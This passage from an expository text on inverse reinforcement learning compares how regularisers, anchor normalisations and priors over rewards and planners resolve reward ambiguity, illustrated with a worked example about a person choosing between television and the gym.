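Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) = Ψ(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) Ψ(s′),

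where the marks over γ and T indicate the second environment, can hold for every s and a only if Φ or Ψ is constant. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, identification fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward.

Ana's two timetables do not quite meet this condition. Evenings and mornings alternate under both, so we could add 1 to every evening's reward and subtract 1/0.9 from every morning's without changing any choice. This ambiguity is harmless as long as evenings and mornings keep alternating. In practice, environments that differ only slightly cause more trouble. If the new timetable barely altered how Ana slept, the observer would have to estimate m from a tiny change in her behaviour, and a few unusual evenings could greatly change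 the estimate. Cao and colleagues likewise note that their equations must be well conditioned to keep small errors in the estimated policies from becoming large errors in the reward.

An observer who can choose the environments can narrow down the reward further. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner free to set the transition probabilities can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. Observers of people rarely have such freedom. Nobody can rearrange a person's life to separate what the person enjoys from its consequences, and the person's preferences may change with the environment.

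Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) compares the changes to a reward that would not show up in a given source of data with the changes that would not affect an intended use. Either reward is enough to reproduce Ana's evenings under the old timetable, but an observer who has seen only those evenings needs a rule for choosing between the rewards before planning for the new timetable.

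### The widest margin and the smallest reward

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* contains one of the earliest such rules. It assumes that the person always takes the best action, π(s), and that the reward R(s) depends only on the situation. Since zero everywhere would fit, the rule needs a reason to select something else. It finds the R that maximises

Σ [Q(s, π(s)) − max Q(s, a)] − λ Σ |R(s)|,

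where both sums run over situations and the maximum runs over the actions the person does not take. R must also make π(s) at least as good as every alternative, and each R(s) must lie between −R_max and R_max.

The bracket is the *margin*, the amount by which the person's action beats the next-best action. A wide margin means that the reward makes the observed behaviour clearly best rather than tied with others. The last term is an L1 penalty, which subtracts λ (lambda) times the total absolute size of the rewards. The Gradient notes that this encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few situations. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that without the limit R_max, the reward has no bound. When the penalty is weak, doubling R doubles the whole score, so there would be no best R. Because the policy is known, each Q is a weighted sum of the entries of R, and standard linear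 programming software can solve the problem.

To show the effect of λ, we can treat Ana as if she always watched television, and add an afternoon to each day that is good after a rested morning and dull after a tired one. With R_max = 1, the margin on an evening is 0.9 times the difference between the two mornings' rewards plus 0.81 times the difference between the two afternoons' rewards. A situation's reward stays nonzero only while its weight in the margin exceeds λ.

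| Penalty λ | Mornings (rested, tired) | Afternoons (good, dull) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.81 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Between 0.81 and 0.9 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When the penalty weight λ is small, the inferred reward has Ana caring about mornings and afternoons, and when it is larger, only about mornings. Above 0.9 the reward is zero, which implies that what she does in the evenings reflects no preference at all. Her behaviour doesn't determine the right value of λ, so whoever sets it decides how much of her behaviour the reward explains.

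The restriction to R(s) has an even larger effect. A reward that depends only on the situation cannot reward Ana for watching television, unless the description of the next morning records what she did the night before. The observer has therefore excluded the television reward before the calculation starts. The calculation always assigns evenings a reward of zero, because their reward does not affect the margin and any other number would add to the penalty.

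Widening the margin also lacks a general justification. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) classes it as a heuristic, justified mainly when the aim is to imitate the person in the same environment. People often act on slight preferences, and widening the margin will exaggerate them.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a probabilistic alternative in 2008. The observer lists features of behaviour, such as minutes of television or hours of sleep, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If f(τ) lists the feature totals along a path τ (tau) and θ (theta) lists the weights, then in an environment without chance events

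P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and better paths are exponentially more so. The observer fits the weights by maximising the average log probability of the observed paths. The gradient, which gives the direction of steepest improvement, is

f̄ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

the person's average feature totals minus the totals that the model expects. If Ana watches more television than the model predicts, its weight goes up, and if she watches less, it goes down. The fitting stops when the two sets of averages match.

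Many distributions over paths match the same averages. The fitted one has the greatest entropy, meaning that it is as spread out as the averages permit. The reason to use it is that it adds no regularities beyond those the observer chose to measure. But entropy selects only a distribution over behaviour, so it does not choose between rewards whose weights give the same distribution.

Suppose the observer lists "television" and "rested morning" as features, and scores one evening and the following morning together without discounting. Under the old timetable the features always occur together, so Ana's behaviour fixes only the sum of their weights, 2.94. If the fitting starts with both weights at zero, they receive identical gradients at every step and end at 1.47 each. A small penalty on the squared weights would select the same split. Without the penalty, unequal starting weights would give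 a different split that fits equally well, so the inferred weight on television depends on where the fitting starts.

Cao and colleagues raise a different objection, that the usual formula for path probabilities treats the person as short-sighted because it matches a planner whose value function is constant. This objection does not apply when nothing happens by chance and the future is undiscounted. The value of each new situation then cancels along the path, so a far-sighted planner gives the same probabilities as the formula for paths that start and end in the same places. With discounting or chance events, the probabilities can differ.

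### Regularisers as measures of mismatch

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) shows what a regulariser does when the learner infers a reward and then acts on it in the same environment. They work with a cost function c, which is a reward with its sign reversed, and a regulariser ψ (psi) that charges ψ(c) for using it. Let ρ_π(s, a) be the discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in situation s, and ρ_E the same count for the person, whom they call the expert. The learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by

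Σ (ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)) c(s, a).

Inference looks for a cost function that makes the expert cheap compared with the alternatives, after subtracting ψ(c). Planning then looks for the policy that is cheapest under that cost function. Ho and Ermon prove that the two steps together yield the policy that minimises

−H(π) + ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E).

H(π) is the policy's entropy. The function ψ*, called the convex conjugate of ψ, is the largest value, over all cost functions, of the learner's cost minus the expert's cost minus the penalty ψ assigns to that cost function. The objective no longer depends on a particular cost function, so in the observed environment, choosing a regulariser amounts to choosing how to measure the mismatch between the learner's behaviour and the expert's.

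Three choices of ψ lead to three familiar methods. If ψ is constant, it penalises all cost functions equally, so the cost assigned to any difference in behaviour can grow without limit. The learner must then match the expert's counts exactly, and so copies rare actions and accidents as closely as habits.

*Apprenticeship learning* sets ψ to zero for a chosen class of cost functions and to infinity for all others. The mismatch is then the largest amount by which the learner's cost exceeds the expert's under any function in that class. When the class contains weighted sums of a few features, the learner has to match the expert only on those features. It will do well by the expert's own standards if the true cost belongs to the class, but it may ignore whatever the class leaves out.

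For the third method, Ho and Ermon designed a ψ that adapts to the data. It charges little for cost functions that assign the expert's actions very low costs, and an infinite amount for any that fail to keep costs below zero. The mismatch then equals the best score of a classifier D trained to tell the two sources apart,

max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where E_π and E_E are averages over the learner's and the expert's actions. This is *adversarial imitation*: one network learns to distinguish learner from expert, while the learner trains to make that impossible.

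When the learner succeeds, the classifier does no better than chance and can't guide planning elsewhere. A related method, adversarial IRL, is designed to extract a usable reward by splitting the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that when the learner matches the expert perfectly, the score equals log π(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities. This is the part of the reward that the identifiability theorem already fixed. Separating a reward from it requires further conditions, including a reward that depends only on the situation, an environment without chance events and enough connections between situations.

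### Few changes and few features

Some recent methods select the reward with the simplest structure from all those that explain the behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study people whose preferences change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse because an observer can add a different potential at every step. They minimise a penalty over all reward sequences r₀, …, r_(T−1) that reproduce the policy exactly.

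Their first penalty counts how many times the reward changes. The authors cite Occam's razor, arguing that less erratic rewards are easier to interpret and better reflect the structure of a task. Minimising such a count is generally hard, but here an efficient algorithm finds the exact minimum. It works backwards from the last step and extends each interval for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the behaviour in it.

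The authors tested the algorithm in a simulated five-by-five grid over 50 steps, with ten random reward functions that each changed five times. Given the exact policy, or 8 million recorded paths, it recovered all five changes. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million paths and 1.1 with 200,000. The authors present this as an advantage because the algorithm gives a simpler explanation when data are scarce. But an observer who trusted the result from 200,000 paths would conclude that preferences had changed about once, when they had changed five times and there was too little data to detect the rest.

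Their second penalty favours rewards built from few features. They arrange the rewards as a matrix with one column for each time step and aim to minimise its rank, which is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums can produce all the others. Since minimising rank is also hard, they instead minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute. Unlike maximum-entropy IRL, this method does not need a list of features in advance.

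One test used a simulated agent with two drives, to reach home and to reach water, whose strengths drifted over time. A reward inferred in the open grid was then used to plan in a grid with new barriers. The score was the average log probability of the truly optimal behaviour, so higher is better. The true reward scored −1.250 and the low-rank reward −1.252, compared with −1.324 for maximum-entropy IRL with an unchanging reward and −1.355 for an earlier method for changing rewards. In a grid where some cells tended to hold the agent in place, the true reward scored −1.222 and the low-rank reward −1.244, and both again beat the two alternatives.

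These results show good transfer to a new environment, which is where the choice of reward matters. But the true reward was built from two features, so a preference for few features was correct by construction. The experiment shows that the rule works when a person's wants depend on few features, but it doesn't test whether real people's wants do.

### The average of all the candidates

Lazzati and Metelli look for a rule that assumes no such structure. They sort existing methods by how each handles the *feasible set*, the set of all rewards that explain the behaviour. A best-case method uses any reward in the set as if it were the right one. A worst-case method selects the policy whose greatest possible loss over the set is smallest. This policy can be very cautious and hard to compute. An average-case method minimises the expected loss under some weighting of the rewards in the set.

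The value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward. A planner therefore needs only that one reward, the *centroid* of the set. The feasible set has no bounds, so Lazzati and Metelli must first restrict it to a finite region. They show that the most common choice, a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1, makes some policies more probable than others before any data are observed. They instead use a region that limits the values the rewards produce, which they show gives all the relevant policies equal weight.

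After rescaling, the centroid for an expert who always takes the best action is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in the situations the expert visited. The centroid for the entropy-regularised planner is log π(a | s). This follows from the identifiability theorem, by which every feasible reward is log π(a | s), up to scale, plus a shaping term. The region contains equally many shaping terms in each direction, so they average to zero.

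The centroid therefore rewards people for doing what they already do. Lazzati and Metelli prove that planning with it in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the person's true reward. They also tried it in a ten-by-ten grid after reversing the arrow actions, so that the action for moving right now moved left. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited. If the expert had pressed the right arrow to reach a goal on the right, repeating that action would now lead away from it. The average over all the candidates minimises expected loss under their weighting, but it need not resemble anything a person might plausibly want. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had found log π(a | s) prone to errors in new environments and had added assumptions to avoid them. They defend it as the best choice on average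 when no such assumptions are available.

### Fixing one payoff at zero

Economists who estimate models of sequential choice usually remove the ambiguity by convention. In every situation they choose one action, the *anchor*, and set its payoff to a known number, typically zero. Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines uses replacement as the anchor and specifies its payoff as part of the model.

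Kang sets out how this identifies everything else. With β = 1 and zero payoff for the anchor action a₀, the value of a situation must satisfy

V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′).

Every quantity in this equation except V is observable, and the equation has exactly one solution. Once we know V, we can use the choice probabilities to calculate the value of every other action, then subtract the discounted value of what follows to get that action's immediate payoff. For Ana, the anchors are the gym in the evening and getting up in the morning. The calculation recovers the television reward exactly, with 2.94 for television and zero for everything else.

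Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it does not limit the preferences over actions that the model can represent. This is right for the observed environment, where the other payoffs can be chosen to reproduce any policy. But setting the payoff of getting up to zero after both good and bad nights assumes that Ana doesn't care how she sleeps. The old timetable offers no evidence for this assumption, whereas an economist can at least look up the engine's replacement cost.

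In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) ask researchers to declare their normalisations. Readers can then at least check whether a forecast about a toll or a road closure would change under a different normalisation.

### Ana under the new timetable

Here the observer has seen Ana only under the old timetable and must advise her friend before the new one starts. Every rule below reproduces Ana's old behaviour of watching television on 95% of evenings.

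| Rule | Selected reward | Best act under the new timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Gym and getting up fixed at zero | Television 2.94, all else 0 | Television |
| Smallest total size of payoffs | Television 2.94 above the gym, mornings 0 | Television |
| Centroid, log π(a \| s) | Television −0.05, gym −3.00, mornings 0 | Television |
| Rewards for situations only | Rested morning 3.27 above a tired one | Gym |
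| Maximum entropy with both features, weights starting at zero | Television 1.47, rested morning 1.47 | Either, equally good |

Because of discounting, the rule that minimises total size favours explaining Ana's choice by a payoff for television over a payoff for a rested morning. The rested morning arrives one step later, so it needs a payoff of 3.27 to have the same effect as 2.94 in the evening. An L1 penalty on payoffs will thus tend to attribute a choice to the act instead of its delayed results, whatever the person's reasons. The penalty also doesn't select a unique reward. A payoff of 2.94 for television has the same size as a payoff of −2.94 for the gym, so the penalty leaves open whether Ana likes television or dislikes the gym.

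Shaping itself does not cause the disagreement. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, provided the reward depends on where each action led. The fully shaped television reward would be 2.94 for television followed by a tired morning and −2.94 for the gym followed by a rested one. With 3.27 for the rested morning itself, television would still be the better choice. The sleep reward is zero for both of those evenings. The two rewards match on every evening that the old timetable allowed and differ only on combinations of act and morning that the observer has never seen.

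## Priors over rewards and over how people plan

A regulariser selects one reward from those that explain a person's behaviour. A learner can instead keep every candidate and give each a probability, but it then needs a prior that sets how plausible each reward is before any behaviour is observed. If how the person plans is also unknown, the learner needs a prior over planners too, and the choice between Models B and D depends mostly on that prior.

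### Probabilities for rewards

Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which one action can lead to any of three places. A person who keeps taking that action may be after any of the three, so they compute a probability for every reward function R:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ exp(α Σ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) × P(R).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", the sum runs over the recorded actions, and α has the same role as β in Boltzmann rationality. A reward gains probability if the recorded actions have high values under it.

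The formula leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, the sum over all available actions, which also depends on R. Choi and Kim write it out in full. If we raise the payoffs of both television and the gym by 1, Ana's behaviour should stay the same, but over twenty evenings the short formula's value would grow by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, even counting only each evening's own payoff. Including the denominator cancels this increase.

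### What four priors assume about wants

Ramachandran and Amir discuss four priors. Under a uniform prior, every payoff up to some limit is equally plausible. Gaussian and Laplace priors both suit problems in which most situations matter little, but a Laplace prior has a sharper peak at zero and makes very large payoffs more likely. Their Beta prior makes payoffs near the bottom or top of the range most plausible, which suits a task with a few goals and nothing else of interest.

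To compare them, suppose we know from a long record under the old timetable that Ana watches television on 95% of evenings without a booking. We set the payoffs of the gym and a tired morning to zero, and write x for the payoff of television and m for that of a rested morning. If β is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, we can infer from her behaviour only that x + 0.9m = 2.94. All the pairs on this line fit equally well, so the prior alone determines how probability is spread along it.

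| Prior on each payoff | Most probable x and m | Mean x and m |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | None stands out | 1.72 and 1.36 |
| Gaussian around 0 | 1.63 and 1.46 | 1.63 and 1.46 |
| Laplace around 0, scale 1 | 2.94 and 0 | 1.61 and 1.48 |
| Beta from 0 to 5 | Peaks at 2.94 and 0, and at 0 and 3.27 | 1.44 and 1.67 |

The Gaussian prior penalises large payoffs heavily, so it gives more weight to two moderate wants than to one strong one. The Laplace prior peaks where Ana cares only about television, but the peak is very slight because moving from television towards sleep barely changes the total size of the payoffs. Its mean is close to the Gaussian mean. The Beta prior has peaks at the television reward and the sleep reward. Its mean lies between them and describes a woman with two moderate wants, which is much less plausible under this prior than one strong want.

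These differences affect predictions. Under the new timetable, where the gym leaves Ana rested and television leaves her tired, the most probable reward under the Laplace prior gives a 95% chance of television, while the mean gives 57%. The uniform prior's limit also affects predictions, even though a learner may choose this prior to avoid favouring any reward. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 changes the mean to 1.97 and 1.08 and increases the predicted chance of television under the new timetable from 62% to 73%.

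A learner that knows something about a problem can use a more informative prior. Ramachandran and Amir tried this on simulated adventure games in which a player collects treasure and avoids guards. In these games, situations that differ in only one detail, such as whether a door is locked after the player has taken the treasure, tend to have similar rewards. Using a prior that favoured such similarity, they recovered the rewards significantly better than with a uniform or Gaussian prior. Because the games did have this structure, the result supports using correct knowledge, but it doesn't help a learner decide whether its knowledge is correct.

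### The mean and the mode

To choose a single reward, a learner must summarise the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir note that the mean minimises the expected squared error and the median the expected absolute error. They also prove that a planner loses the least on average by planning for the mean reward. The reason is the same as for Lazzati and Metelli's centroid.

Choi and Kim prefer the posterior mode, the most probable reward, to the posterior mean. They describe a chain of five situations with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and a reward of 1 at the right end. One action usually moves the person to the right, and the other returns them to the left end. The best policy is to try to move right in every situation, and the person in the data does so. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean implied that someone at the left end should stay there. With a uniform prior,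 the mean gave the wrong action in two situations. The mode gave the correct action in all five situations with both priors.

The mean fails here because Boltzmann rationality allows mistakes, so rewards under which some of the recorded actions were errors keep some probability and are included in the mean. This does not contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which concerns the average loss over everything the learner considers possible. A reward that disagrees with one of the person's actions could be correct if the person might have erred, but in Choi and Kim's example the person made no errors.

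Choi and Kim also tested how much the prior matters, using simulated grids with rewards drawn from a Gaussian. In their smallest problem, the most probable reward was off by 4.45 under a uniform prior and by 0.83 under the true Gaussian prior. But planning with either reward in the same grid lost almost the same amount, 0.13 and 0.16. So a poor prior can't be detected from how well a learner performs in a familiar environment.

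### When evidence overturns a prior

For Ana's bookings, we can give each model a prior of 2^−L, where L is the model's description length in bits. Model A, in which Ana likes television and ignores bookings, is 10 bits shorter than Model B, in which she wants the gym but gives in, so Model A starts out 1,024 times as probable.

Each evening then changes the odds. On an evening without a booking, Ana watches television, which has a probability of 95% under Model B and 75% under Model A, so the odds move towards Model B by a factor of 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27. On an evening with a booking, she goes to the gym, and the factor is 0.95/0.25, or 3.8. The table assumes one booking in every four evenings.

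| Evenings seen | Odds between A and B | Odds between B and D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 for A | Even |
| 12 | 2.2 to 1 for A | Even |
| 16 | 3.5 to 1 for B | Even |
| 20 | 27 to 1 for B | Even |
| 40 | About 737,000 to 1 for B | Even |

After twenty evenings, Models B and D each have a probability of 47%, Model C, the bare list, has 4%, and Model A has 2%. With further evenings, the remaining 6% moves to Models B and D in equal shares. The learner becomes almost certain what Ana will do but remains just as unsure as before whether she wants to be at the gym.

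Data can override a prior only between hypotheses that predict different behaviour, and only if the situations in which they differ occur. If their predictions differ only slightly, this takes a lot of data. For example, if one hypothesis gives television a 95% chance and its rival gives 94%, and the first is right, overturning odds of 1,024 to 1 takes about 7,400 evenings on average, or twenty years. No amount of data can overturn a prior of zero, which is what a learner gives Model B if it considers only Boltzmann-rational planners.

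### Why a likelihood needs a prior over planners

The likelihood of a reward is an average over planners, weighted by their prior probabilities. If the learner knows Ana's policy exactly, each planner either turns the reward into that policy or does not, so the likelihood is the total prior probability of the planners that do. We assume that planners and rewards are independent, though a learner could believe that people with certain wants tend to have certain weaknesses in planning.

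The learner assigns a prior probability of 80% to a steady planner, which does what the person wants apart from a few slips, and 20% to a yielding planner, which gives in to television unless there is a booking. If Ana wants the gym, the steady planner would send her there every evening. Only the yielding planner produces her policy, so the likelihood of that reward is 0.2. If she likes television but dislikes waste, both planners produce her policy, since giving in to television makes no difference to someone who wanted it anyway. The likelihood is then 1, so her behaviour favours this reward by 5 to 1. If each planner had a prior probability of 50%, the same twenty evenings would favour it by 2 to 1.

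A learner that treats all planners as equally probable, to avoid taking a position on how Ana plans, learns nothing about what she wants. If we ignore slips, Ana has four possible policies, because she has two actions in each of two situations. A planner maps each reward to one of these policies. For any given reward, exactly a quarter of all possible planners produce Ana's policy, so every reward has a likelihood of 1/4 and the posterior over rewards equals the prior. A prior that favours simple planner-reward pairs also has problems, though it might seem a better neutral choice.

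### Boltzmann noise and the strength of wants

Most commonly, all the prior probability goes on Boltzmann rationality. Behaviour then fixes only the product of β and the size of a want, so the split between them depends on the learner's priors over each. A prior that favours small wants will make Ana look more consistent.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner with the wrong β still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because the error only multiplies the reward by a positive number. The error does matter when a learner compares people. Suppose Ana and a flatmate want different programmes on the same television. A learner that assumes the same β for both will conclude that whoever chooses more consistently cares more, although that person may just be less distracted.

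### Temptation and changes of mind

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, let the learner consider a wider range of planners. People in their model may have false beliefs, and they may discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of something d days away by 1 + kd. A person with k = 1 takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is 55, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since 110/32 is more than 100/31. When the thirtieth day arrives, they switch to the $100. Someone with a constant discount factor never reverses a preference in this way.

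Hyperbolic discounters differ in whether they foresee such changes. A *naive* person expects to keep valuing things as they do now, while a *sophisticated* person predicts their later choices correctly. In the paper's example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is naive and did not expect to be tempted. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

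The learner's prior treats the person's likes, beliefs, noise, strength of discounting and type as independent, each uniform over a limited range. From Alice's walk it infers that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnut shop, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the shop.

In another case, the learner observed someone eat at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's longer route to the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. The 0.59 depends on the prior over planners, and it rises as that prior gives less probability to very noisy choice.

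Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements in three experiments:

- In the first, 120 people rated four explanations of a walk, after seeing evidence that the walker liked the café. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's walk and to avoiding it for Beth's.
- In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that evidence. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation, and both placed false beliefs and ordinary preferences above hyperbolic discounting.
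- In the third, 50 people saw the three meals, and 54% judged that the person preferred the café. The reported margin of 7 points includes an even split.

The match between 54% and 0.59 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first number is a share of people and the second is one learner's degree of confidence. If every participant had been 59% confident in the café, all of them might have chosen it. The experiments show that people readily explain choices by temptation, an explanation that Boltzmann rationality does not allow. Because the walkers were invented, the experiments don't show that these explanations are true. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority.

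A bias the learner knows about can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever their reward, so their choice reveals nothing about it. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize they value more, so the learner can infer their preference from the direction they take.

### A test that could separate Models B and D

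Hyperbolic discounting makes Model B precise. Suppose television is worth 2 to Ana immediately, while the gym is worth 3 but she feels the benefit a day later. With k = 1, the gym is worth only 1.5 on the evening itself, so she watches television. If wasting a booking lowers the value of television by 1, to 1, she goes to the gym. But a week ahead, television is worth 2/8 = 0.25 and the gym 3/9 ≈ 0.33, so she prefers the gym even without a booking.

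Her friend can therefore ask her a week in advance whether to book a class. If Ana is sophisticated, she foresees that she will stay in without a booking, so she accepts. Under Model D she declines, because a booking would keep her from the television she prefers. Suppose acceptance has a 95% chance under Model B and a 5% chance under Model D. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds in favour of Model B by 19. A learner who began at 4 to 1 for Model D would reach about 1,700 to 1 for Model B after three acceptances.

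A refusal would be harder to interpret. If Ana is naive, she expects to go to the gym with or without a booking, so she may not bother to accept one.

The test also needs an assumption about why Ana accepts. She may find it awkward to refuse a friend, in which case an amended Model D predicts the acceptances as well as Model B does, and the odds between them stop changing. Even if observers agree that she discounts hyperbolically, they still have to decide which of her choices expresses what she wants. Evans and colleagues take the undiscounted values as her preferences, and so trust the choice she makes in advance. Another observer might trust the choice she makes on the evening, when she knows how tired she is. Either decision is a *normative assumption*, meaning one that concerns what people want or what counts as a mistake and cannot be derived from observed behaviour.

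### Planners learned from data

If nobody knows which biases a person has, one option is to learn the planner along with the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that maps a reward and an environment to a policy. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. That assumption isn't enough by itself, so they added another, in two versions.

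In one version, the learner knows the person's rewards in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks and then uses it to infer rewards in the others. In the other version, the learner knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Starting from an optimal planner acts as a prior because the fitted planner tends to stay near it.

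The researchers simulated twelve kinds of people in 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring the true reward the plan obtained, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The table shows results for five of the twelve kinds and the average over all twelve. An overconfident person overestimates the chance that the most likely outcome will happen.

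| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, starting near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

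On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. The worst results came from assuming that a noisy person was optimal, because the learner then had to find a reward that made every mistake worthwhile. But the neural network was an imprecise planner. For an optimal person, an exact planning method recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that, until such networks improve, this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

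The most telling result came from removing the initial training on optimal planners. The average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, so the inferred rewards were almost useless. Yet these rewards and planners together predicted the person's behaviour better than before. In new grids with the walls moved, they predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. Choosing between the two versions by how well they predicted behaviour, even in new environments, would therefore have favoured the one with much worse rewards.

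### What a wrong planner costs

Skalse and Abate's first paper works out which mistakes about the planner still let a learner infer an acceptable reward. The looser of its two standards requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality meets the looser standard whenever the person tries every action sometimes and takes the best action most often, whatever the exact pattern of mistakes. Under the stricter standard, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong β. A learner that assumes the person is always optimal can't be sure of meeting either standard if that assumption is wrong in any way. Model B fails even the looser condition, because on evenings without a booking the action Ana takes most often is not the one she values most.

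With any of the usual planners, a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to can lead to errors in the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the learner's discount factor differs from the person's at all, the distance between the inferred and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they describe as very large. The same holds for a wrong belief about the environment.

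For example, suppose Ana discounts by 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.8. The inferred payoffs must then satisfy x + 0.8m = 2.94, which allows 34.94 for television and −40 for a rested morning. With Ana's actual discount factor, these payoffs make television worth 34.94 − 36, or about 1.06 less than the gym, which reverses her preference. The error depends on two large payoffs that nearly cancel. If the learner had assumed 0.89, the payoff of a rested morning would have to be below −294 to reverse the preference.

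A prior that makes such enormous payoffs improbable would protect the learner here. Skalse and Abate make a related point in the first paper. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set with probability 1 − δ, and the learner returns a reward from that set whenever one fits. A guarantee that holds for every reward in the set then holds overall with probability at least 1 − δ. This protection depends on the learner being right about which rewards are likely. Researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so we should expect errors in the discount factor. The 2024 paper leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

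Another theorem in that paper shows that a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to an inferred reward at nearly the greatest possible distance from the true one. It applies to any planner in which small changes to the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, including the Boltzmann planner. Someone who chooses television 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time, but their inferred preferences are opposite. The distance ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts this reversal as a complete error even though the preference is slight either way. These theorems describe the worst case, not the typical error. Ana watches television on 95% of evenings without a booking, so the record would have to be very wrong to reverse her inferred preference.

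### People who are still learning

Bayesian IRL usually assumes that a person's policy stays fixed, but someone who has just moved to a new town may try several ways of spending an evening before finding the best one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer while the person is still finding out what they like. The observer sees the person's actions but not the rewards the person receives.

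They consider two assumptions about how people learn. A *no-regret* learner's average loss per step, compared with the best fixed policy, shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can learn the best action from such a person. When the person faces a single repeated choice, the observer can simply guess that their latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the bound on the person's total loss.

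In general, the observer can't learn the rest of the reward. Someone who always chooses the same action has no regret if that action is the only good one, but also none if all actions are equally good. Whatever method the observer uses, there is some no-regret learner for whom the observer's error about the reward grows in proportion to time.

The other assumption is that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using an estimate of the reward that approaches the truth. The observer can then estimate the rewards by taking logarithms of how often the person has chosen each action and dividing by β. If the person's total estimation error grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the observer's average error per step goes to zero. This result requires the observer to know β and the person to have tried every action. The method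 recovers only differences between rewards, so the observer must fix their total by convention.

Both assumptions allow people to make early mistakes but not lasting ones. If Model B is right, Ana loses something on nearly every evening without a booking, and her average loss never shrinks. An observer using either assumption will conclude that she has learned she prefers television.

### Several people who all fall short

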